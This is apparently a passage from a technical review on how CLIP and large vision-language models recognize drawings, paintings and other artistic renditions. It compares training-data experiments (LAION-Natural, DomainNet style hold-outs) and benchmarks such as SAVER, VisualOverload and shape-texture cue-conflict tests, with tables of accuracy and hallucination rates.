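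Suppose the test image is a sketch of a dog, and the closest ImageNet photograph has a similarity of 0.6. The group would remove a LAION sketch of a similar dog at 0.8 and keep a sketch of a cat at 0.5, unless the cat sketch was too close to another test image. For every test image, no remaining LAION image is closer than the closest ImageNet photograph. Before this filtering, the group removed duplicates within LAION, which halved it to about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They then trained a new CLIP model on each version.

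| Training set | Images deleted | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet, 201 million images | – | 68.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

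Removing training images that closely resembled those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, a relative loss of 11%. An ImageNet classifier that does equally well on photographs would be expected to classify only about 14% of the sketches correctly. The similar training images therefore account for a small part of CLIP's lead. The researchers suggested that CLIP learns more general features from the scale and variety of its data.

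### Why removing a style is a different test

The pruning removed sketches that resembled the test sketches but left others. A model trained on the remaining images could still learn that a pencil line stands for an edge and that artists often leave fur blank. The test therefore shows that CLIP did not need training images close to the test images, but not that it could understand sketches without training on any. The group acknowledged this in 2023 and said that a real test would require a program that could recognize every image in a style, which they considered hard to define.

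They built such a program a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) used it to sort LAION into natural images and renditions, and found that the earlier pruning had left most of the renditions in place. Clear renditions made up at least 7.9% of the 200 million images before pruning and 6.4% afterwards, which is still more than 11 million pictures. In ImageNet's training set, the figure is 0.4%.

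### Sorting web images into photographs and renditions

The 2024 group began by labelling 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A single annotator checked a rough classifier's guesses, 25 images at a time. The labels depend mostly on texture. An image with fine, lifelike texture counts as natural, even if it is a high-quality computer rendering, and an image with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. Collages, tattoos on clearly visible skin, and sculptures surrounded by real objects count as ambiguous.

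The group used 13,000 of the labelled images to train several classifiers on top of a large CLIP model, and kept 3,000 for choosing between them and 3,000 for a final test. To get very pure sets of natural images and renditions, they accepted an image only when a classifier's confidence was above a threshold at which it was right 98% of the time on the 3,000 images used for choosing. The best classifier for natural images was a CLIP model fine-tuned on the three labels. The best one for renditions estimated how much more likely an image was to come from the renditions than from everything else.

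These strict settings yielded 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition), leaving 64% of LAION in neither set. With ordinary settings, the classifiers put 61% of the images in the natural class, 14% in the rendition class and 25% in between.

Even 14% may be too low. The annotator labelled 4,978 of the 19,000 images (26%) as renditions. If the sample was random, as the group says, about a quarter of the web images used to train such models are drawings, paintings or graphics.

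### Training on photographs alone

The group then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. They tested the models on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions, after using the same classifiers to remove renditions from the photograph sets and photographs from the rendition sets. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training set of 57 million images | Photographs | Renditions |
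|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained only on natural images did at least as well as the others on photographs, but classified less than half as many renditions correctly. The group repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural images was only about 40% as accurate as one trained on random LAION images on most of the rendition test sets. Because this ratio hardly changed with size, they expect it to hold for larger training sets.

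They conclude that web data creates only an illusion of generalization, and that CLIP trained on one kind of image does about as badly on the other as ImageNet classifiers did. The first conclusion is somewhat too strong. The test sets have between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, while the photo-trained model was right 17.8% of the time. Some of what it learned from photos does carry over to drawings, though much less than the 2021 scores suggested.

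Researchers have been slow to change how they test CLIP in response to this finding. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still uses ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch to test how well the model performs on images unlike its training data.

### What the sorting errors do to the result

On the final test images, 95% of those the classifiers accepted as natural were natural by the annotator's labels, a little below the target of 98%. This would leave between one and three million drawings and borderline images in LAION-Natural. These images can only have helped the photo-trained model recognize renditions, so the true effect of training without art is probably larger than the table shows.

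The strict settings also removed more than half of the natural images. If the remaining images were a narrow selection, the photo-trained model might do badly on renditions because it had learned too little about the objects. This seems unlikely, because the model did well on photographs of the same ImageNet and DomainNet classes that the rendition tests use.

The discarded ambiguous images are a more serious complication. A photograph of a tattooed arm or a carved horse in a field combines features of photographs and art, and may help a model connect the two. The random LAION images include many such images, so part of the lead of the model trained on them could come from ambiguous images instead of renditions. However, models trained on the two mixed sets, which contain almost nothing but clear photographs and clear renditions, did as well as the model trained on random images, so ambiguous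 images are not needed to explain its lead.

Two other annotators relabelled the test images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them. But the labelling rules depend on texture, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when a model has never trained on simplified texture. Some realistic paintings count as natural under these rules. In a sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet's painting category, the annotator labelled 101 as natural and 104 as ambiguous. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about lifelike oil paintings, and little about tattoos and handmade objects, which are still among the hardest images for recent detectors.

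### How much art does a model need?

Replacing 13 million of the 57 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions from 17.8% to 40.8% and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. Replacing another 3 million added only 1.3 points, so a moderate amount of art seems to bring most of the benefit.

The paper is inconsistent about the best mixture. According to the main text, a model does best overall with one to three natural images per rendition, but the figure caption gives one to three renditions per natural image. Both ranges include an equal mix. LAION has roughly four natural images per rendition, so under either version a model would benefit from a higher proportion of art than a web crawl provides.

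Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added renditions to natural training sets of different sizes. The more natural images a model had, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This is hard to explain if the model simply stores drawings alongside photographs. It seems to learn much of what a horse looks like from photographs, and then to learn how artists simplify things from a small number of drawings. The coverage and abstraction explanations are therefore compatible, since a model could learn to abstract because its data covers many styles.

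A related objection is that people, including the Berkeley raters, also grew up seeing many pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues want models to generalize to renditions without training on them because people are good at reading abstract pictures. But a model trained only on photographs is at a disadvantage that no ordinary adult has.

The objection has a weakness, because people can recognize a giraffe in a woodcut even if they have only seen woodcuts of other things. A fairer test would train the model on woodcuts of other things, or on other kinds of art, and then check whether it recognizes a woodcut of a giraffe.

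### A familiar style with an unfamiliar class

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models on captioned photographs and added DomainNet images in five styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw. They held back some classes in one style and tested the models on those images. The table shows accuracy on sketches of the held-back classes. All the models had trained on photographs of these classes.

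| Sketches in the training data | No other artistic styles in training | Other artistic styles in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Of other classes that the test offers as answers | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Of classes that the test does not offer as answers | 27.1 | 36.9 |
| Including the held-back classes | – | 44.3 |

The control model, which had trained on sketches of the tested classes, scored 44.3%. Training on clipart, paintings and the other styles, without adding any sketches, raised accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1% and closed 43% of the gap to the control. Also adding sketches of unrelated things closed 70% of the gap. A model can therefore get most of the benefit of training on sketches of dogs from other styles and sketches of other things. The remaining 30% seems to require sketches of the class itself, at least at this scale.

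The second row is surprising because training on some sketches slightly lowered the score. Kempf and colleagues think the models learned a shortcut. Suppose the training data has sketches of cats and cars, but dogs appear only in photographs. A model can learn that pencil lines go with the words "cat" and "car", and then call a sketched dog a cat. The third row supports this explanation, because the score was better when the sketched classes were not among the possible answers. But it may have been better only because the test left out the wrong answers the model would have chosen. A museum that searches for both common and rare subjects could not leave those answers out.

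Clipart gave similar results. Models trained on the other styles classified about 27% of the held-back clipart correctly, whether or not they had also trained on clipart of other classes. The control classified 36.6% correctly.

The model clearly failed on quickdraw images of the held-back classes. After training on all the other styles and on quickdraw images of some classes, it correctly classified 50.7% of quickdraw images from those classes, but only 1.7% from the held-back ones. The group first suspected the captions, because half of the added images had captions that named the style. When they replaced these with neutral captions such as "an image of a dog", the model's final vectors for quickdraw images moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the held-back classes fell to 0.7%.

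They then identified the units in the network that mattered most for each class in each style. Quickdraw shared fewer of these units with the other styles than those styles shared among themselves. The model had apparently learned to process quickdraw largely separately, in a way that worked only for the classes it had trained on. Boulton and Hall made much the same criticism of Inception-v3. In the models that generalized better, the final vectors for different styles shared more features.

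These results may also explain why CLIP lost so little accuracy in the 2023 pruning study. The pruned LAION data still had sketches of many other things and art in many other styles, similar to the best of the table's conditions that leave out the tested classes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the main reason may be that CLIP combines known styles with known classes, although they say other causes are possible.

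They partly disagree with Fang and colleagues about the role of captions. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures of images also became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP was consistently better, and they think richer captions may be the reason. They agree with Fang and colleagues that varied images matter more than the training method, since even the classifiers improved.

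The experiment's main weakness is its size. The captioned datasets had between about 500,000 and 10 million images, far fewer than the 400 million that OpenAI used. The captions for the artworks also came from templates. The findings were consistent across three datasets and several networks, but a much larger model might need fewer examples of each style.

### Other tests of new combinations

Most recent work on new combinations concerns objects and their properties rather than artistic style. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for not checking whether their test combinations were missing from the training data. It relates CLIP's results on new combinations to the contents of its pretraining data and concludes that CLIP learns object classes independently of one another. If the same is true of styles,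 CLIP should be able to combine a known style with a known object, as it partly did with sketches.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) is less encouraging. It tested whether models could match colours and spatial relations to the right objects, and found that they did not learn spatial relations independently of the objects involved. These were relations between whole objects, so the finding does not directly contradict the Bath group's claim that the arrangement of parts survives a change of depiction. But it suggests that image-text models may recognize drawings without relying much on arrangement.

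*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) avoids the uncertainty of web data by using computer-generated scenes. It reserves 20% of the combinations of properties such as shape, material and size for testing, so the new combinations are known. This is a cleaner version of the experiment with sketches, but changing an object's material does not change its outline or perspective, while an artist may change both.

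The sketch test can use web data without giving up clean scenes, because LAION-Natural already provides tens of millions of images with most of the art removed. Kempf and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for a larger version of their experiment, which they did not have the computing power to run. That version would also need large collections of each artistic style, which they suggest building by training classifiers to sort web images by style, as the 2024 group did for renditions in general.

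## Large vision-language models asked about artworks

CLIP can only choose among descriptions that a user supplies, whereas a large vision-language model (LVLM) generates its own answer. In most LVLMs, an image encoder, often CLIP or a similar network, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. A small projection network converts these into the kind of vector that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the user's question and generates the answer one word at a time, scoring every word in its vocabulary at each step. *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* credits the quality of current LVLMs partly to encoders trained the way CLIP was, so LVLMs can probably also use what CLIP learned from the art in its training data.

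This design makes naming an object easier than counting or locating it. A model can name a painted dog from just a few tokens that look like a dog, but to count five dogs it has to keep each dog's tokens separate. To draw a box around a dog, it has to find the animal's exact edges, which captions almost never describe. *Object detection with multimodal large vision-language models* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) lists precise localization among the weaknesses of LVLMs and recommends combining them with conventional detectors.

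### The same photographs in five other styles

Most tests of LVLMs on art have no matching photographs, so they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the depiction. *SAVER* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on COCO photographs and on versions that a style-transfer program had redrawn as cartoons, video-game graphics, graffiti, paintings and sketches. Each photograph had at least five labelled objects. The researchers removed poor results by hand, leaving 1,800 images, apparently 300 originals and 300 in each style.

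Each model was asked to describe every image in detail, and the descriptions were checked for objects that were not there. The table gives the percentage of descriptions with at least one invented object. A description that mentions a dog, a bench and a kite counts if the image has no kite, even if the dog and bench are there.

| Model | Photograph | Sketch | Game | Painting | Graffiti | Cartoon |
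|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7 | 17.7 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.3 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 25.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.7 | 37.7 | 31.7 | 34.7 | 37.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 19.7 | 35.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Average of all 13 | 24.7 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 36.5 |

Restyled images led to more captions with inventions than photographs did in 62 of the 65 comparisons. The effect varied widely. Qwen-VL's rate on cartoons was more than double its rate on photographs, while GPT-4o did about as well on sketches as on photographs. Cartoons were the hardest style on average and sketches among the easiest, although photo-trained detectors had done worst on sketches in COCO-O.

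Two of the three exceptions come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had fewer faulty captions on sketches and game graphics than on photographs. But the share of invented objects among those it mentioned rose slightly on both, for example from 6.2% to 7.0% on sketches. It probably mentioned fewer objects in these images and so had fewer chances to make a mistake. Neither measure counts omissions, so a vague caption can score better than a detailed one.

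The style-transfer program may also have changed some objects. It could turn a blurred vase into a bottle, and a model that answered "bottle" would then be marked wrong because the labels come from the photograph. The manual check should have caught the worst cases. Like Kadish and colleagues' repainted photographs, the restyled images also largely keep the photographs' layout, so the comparison shows little about how well models recognize objects that an artist has distorted.

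Li and colleagues attribute the inventions to the language model, which tends to rely less on the image in its later layers and more on which words usually go together. They found that in early layers, the visual tokens gave more support to the names of objects that were present than to the names of absent ones. Their remedy picks the early layer where this support is strongest and adds its word scores to the final ones:

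revised score = final score + α · γ · early-layer score

Here γ measures the strength of the support, and α is a constant that the group set by experiment. For InstructBLIP, an older open model, the change lowered the average rate of faulty captions from 37% to 28% on restyled images and from 25% to 21% on photographs. For MiniGPT-4, both rates fell by about seven points, so the gap between photographs and other styles remained. The method therefore seems to correct a general weakness of these models, which unfamiliar styles make worse in some.

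### Counting in crowded paintings

*VisualOverload* (Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test on real paintings. It uses 150 paintings from museum collections on Google Arts & Culture, each with many figures and several things happening at once. Six people wrote 2,720 questions that require no knowledge of art, such as how many roses are lying on the floor or what colour the leftmost ship's flag is. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 37 models tested and for a program that guesses but keeps its answers consistent with each other.

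| Model | Activity | Colour | Counting | Reading text | Reasoning | Whole scene | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 35.3 | 43.6 | 13.2 | 3.4 | 39.5 | 43.2 | 30.8 |
| InternVL3 38B | 76.7 | 78.5 | 35.4 | 45.8 | 69.8 | 92.2 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.0 | 71.1 | 41.7 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
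| o3 | 74.0 | 69.8 | 36.7 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 94.7 | 69.5 |

The questions about the whole scene include simple ones such as whether there are animals in the picture, and the best models answered over 90% of them correctly. Counting was much harder, and no model got more than 41.7% of the counts right. (The group gives o4-mini's 62.7% as the best score for reading text, but its own results show 72.9% for the open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B.)

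A count was marked correct only if it was exact. But most of the errors were large, and accepting answers within 10% of the true number raised the average score by only 1.6 points. Models usually counted too few objects, and some replied only that there were too many to count. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more often than o3, but o3's answers were closer to the true numbers on average.

When reading inscriptions, models often replaced unfamiliar words with familiar ones, turning the Latin-looking "accidunt" into "accident". They also gave contradictory answers. The group paired each yes/no question with its opposite, such as "Is it day?" and "Is it night?", and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were correct. A model that answers "yes" to both questions is probably responding more to the wording than to the painting. On average, models gave consistent answers to 83% of pairs about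 the whole scene but only 61% of those that required reasoning.

The group also reports that o3, the best model overall, scored only 19.6% on the hardest questions. The group defined these as the questions that at most 20% of the 37 models answered correctly, so low scores on them are largely a result of the definition.

It is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the images being paintings. Gavrikov and colleagues argue that style is not the cause, because three models they examined did well above chance on most of the paintings. But style could still lower accuracy by a few points on every painting without bringing it near zero on any of them. Separating the effects of style and crowding would require similar questions about equally crowded photographs. Gavrikov and colleagues also cite earlier findings that LVLMs count badly in general, so crowding probably matters more than style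 here.

Image size also affects accuracy. The InternVL3 models split an image into at most twelve tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, plus a thumbnail of the whole picture. The tiles hold about 2.4 million pixels in total, while most of the paintings have about 8.3 million. The program therefore shrinks each painting before the encoder processes it, which makes small figures and letters harder to recognize. In tests at several smaller image sizes, text reading got worse the most, while scene recognition hardly changed. Crowley and Zisserman's classifier had the same problem with a landscape containing distant sheep.

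The results table has no human score. The questions are easy for a person with enough time because the annotators wrote them to have one clear answer, but counting dozens of figures is tedious, so people would probably not score 100% either. The Berkeley raters did not fully agree with one another even on the simpler task of boxing the figures in Picasso's paintings.

### Shapes that resemble nothing in particular

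As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of LVLMs on cubist or similarly fragmented art. The dense paintings in *VisualOverload* are mostly naturalistic. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) provides the closest evidence, with a test on abstract shapes that includes human scores.

They used a program to cut shapes out of photographs. It keeps the pixels above a random brightness or colour threshold and takes a connected region, such as a shadow, a patch of rust or part of a cloud. Most of these shapes resemble no particular object. For comparison, they also used outlines of COCO objects such as cars and cats. Each test image has four panels, and the model must choose which of the other three contains the same shape as the first. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct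 answers, out of 500 images per condition, when the program also rotated the shapes.

| | Object outlines, plain colours | Abstract shapes, plain colours | Object outlines, textured | Abstract shapes, textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95 | 90 | 77 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 89 | 79 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96 | 90 | 79 | 63 |
| Grok-2 | 97 | 93 | 85 | 77 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

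Models did worse on the abstract shapes than on the outlines, especially when textures covered both the shape and the background. Eppel and colleagues infer that LVLMs identify a shape mainly by the objects it resembles or by general descriptions such as "ragged" or "bulky". In their explanations, the models often described the same shape differently when its angle or texture changed, and so chose wrongly.

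A further experiment supports this. The group had a model describe each shape separately in words, and a second model chose between the shapes using only the descriptions. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, this raised accuracy on the textured abstract shapes from 58% to 68%. The model had apparently made no use, or poor use, of any knowledge of the shapes that it could not put into words. A small network trained only for this task made no mistakes, so the images contained enough information to solve it.

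The abstract shapes are also more complex and varied than the outlines, which partly confounds the comparison. Matching shapes also differs from recognizing a cubist figure, whose fragments often still look like an eye or a hand. If LVLMs depend on resemblance to known things, they may do well on a Picasso portrait with an intact eye and badly on one made of plain blocks. That would be similar to what the Berkeley group found for its part-based detectors, which relied on pieces of faces.

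### Do they go by shape or by texture?

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested large vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, such as the cat with elephant skin. In one version of the test, the model chose among the sixteen classes. In the other, it wrote a short caption, which a program matched to the class whose name was closest in meaning.

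The models that could do both versions of the task had an average shape bias of 61.6% when choosing from a list of classes and 63.9% when writing captions. Individual models ranged from about 53% to 74%, apart from a few outliers. Both averages are far above the 22% of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and far below the 96% of people. Many of these models use a version of CLIP as their encoder, which has a shape bias of about 60% by itself.

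The shape bias of full LVLMs ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above that of the encoder alone. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the visual tokens carry both shape and texture cues and that the language model selects one. The three models whose scores they could inspect gave nearly all the confidence to a single answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture labels were the two top-scoring answers in only 17.7% of cases.

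They then tried to change the preference through the prompt, for example by telling the model to identify the primary shape in the image. They also had another language model write new prompts and improve them using the resulting scores. With these prompts, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, and accuracy changed little. Prompts could usually move a model further towards texture than towards shape. These results are only a proof of concept, because the automatic search chose its prompts using the test images. People also resist such instructions. Participants whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape still went by shape about 70% of the time.

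A prompt that stresses shape would therefore probably help very little in cataloguing drawings. The test also differs from art, because a pencil drawing of a cat lacks the cat's texture, whereas the test replaces it with a misleading one, such as elephant skin.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that style transfer does not reliably produce separate and equally strong cues, that restricting answers to a few classes distorts a model's predictions, and that shape bias, as a ratio, hides how well a model uses either cue. For example, a model that names the shape in 600 images and the texture in 400 has a shape bias of 60%, and so does a model that names the shape in 60 and the texture in 40. The paper offers a replacement dataset with clearer cue pairs and a score that covers all possible labels.

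No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment on newer LVLMs. In the shape-matching test, which covers somewhat later models, texture still interfered with their use of shape. On abstract shapes that kept their orientation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time with plain colours but 73% when both shape and background were textured. People made no errors in either case.

### Famous paintings and questions that give away the answer

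A model could answer a question about Leonardo's *Last Supper* without using the picture, because thousands of texts describe what is on the table. *CANVAS* (2026), a study of automatic descriptions of artworks for blind and partially sighted people, warns that a model may recognize a famous work and describe it from memory. Even a correct description is then weak evidence that the model could recognize the same objects in an unknown painting.

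*VisualOverload* is partly exposed to this problem. Gavrikov and colleagues call their images fresh and say that this prevents leakage from training data. But the images are scans of old paintings in well-known museums, and many are probably on the web in other copies. The group disguised the file names, but a model could still recognize the paintings. When they asked a newer model, Qwen3.5, which of two paintings was more complex and told it not to identify them, it sometimes tried to identify them anyway. The best protection is that the questions ask about details few texts mention, such as how many roses lie on the floor.

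Other tests control for memory better. The shapes in the matching test come from random regions of photographs, so no caption could have described them. The restyled COCO images are also new, but the models may have trained on the original photographs and their captions. That would inflate their scores on photographs and exaggerate the effect of style.

Obscure paintings would be a more direct control, and there are plenty of them. *ArtSeek* (Fanelli, Vessio and Castellano, 2025) reports that only 13,626 of the 116,475 artworks in its collection have a link to Wikidata. It also reports that LVLMs classify artist, genre and style inconsistently, especially for unfamiliar works. It is unknown whether the same is true of ordinary objects. A dog in an obscure painting may be as easy to recognize as one in a famous painting. A researcher could test this by asking the same questions about both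 kinds of work, or about details cropped from famous ones so that the model can't identify the painting from its composition.

The other shortcut is to guess from the question alone. To measure this, Gavrikov and colleagues tested three strong models on their questions without the paintings. They removed questions that all three answered correctly and that had an obvious giveaway, such as an answer option that stood out as odd. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the remaining questions.

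| Model | Counting, with painting | Counting, without | Colour, with painting | Colour, without | All questions, with painting | All questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 38B | 35.4 | 15.6 | 78.5 | 34.9 | 67.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 30.8 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 26.2 | 63.6 | 24.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 30.9 | 18.1 | 69.8 | 40.3 | 62.7 | 29.2 |

Without the paintings, the models did about as well overall as consistent guessing, which scores 27.2%, but they did better on colour and counting. InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision got 35% and 40% of the colour questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. LLaVA-OneVision also got 18.1% of the counts right, and seeing the painting raised its score by only 13 points. The group's main explanation is that some answers are more common than others. Small numbers are common in the counting questions, so a model that replies "two"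 or "three" is often right. Even the low counting scores therefore overstate how well these models count painted objects. A fairer test would use the same number of paintings for each count.

Questions about absent objects can also expose guessing. Li and colleagues included yes/no questions about objects that were missing from an image but often appear with the ones in it. If the picture shows a plate and a knife, the question might be whether there is a fork. A model that guesses from which objects usually appear together will answer "yes".

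Multiple-choice questions make guessing easier still. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art-history questions from teaching materials, reports that models scoring above 94% on multiple choice can score below 25% when they have to complete a text and below 10% when they have to find errors in one. These tasks are also harder in other ways, so guessing does not explain the whole difference. The gap between answer formats was much smaller in the cue-conflict test, which asked about objects. Models named either the shape or the texture in 78.9% of cases when given a list of classes and in 71.0% when writing captions. The caption figure was lower mostly because some captions were too general to name any class.

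None of these results covers the newest models. The latest commercial models in the *VisualOverload* paper are o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the test with restyled photographs used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Current models may count and read much better. *VisualOverload* scores new submissions on its own server, so its leaderboard may already include later models. It keeps the correct answers private, so those models can't have learned them from the web.
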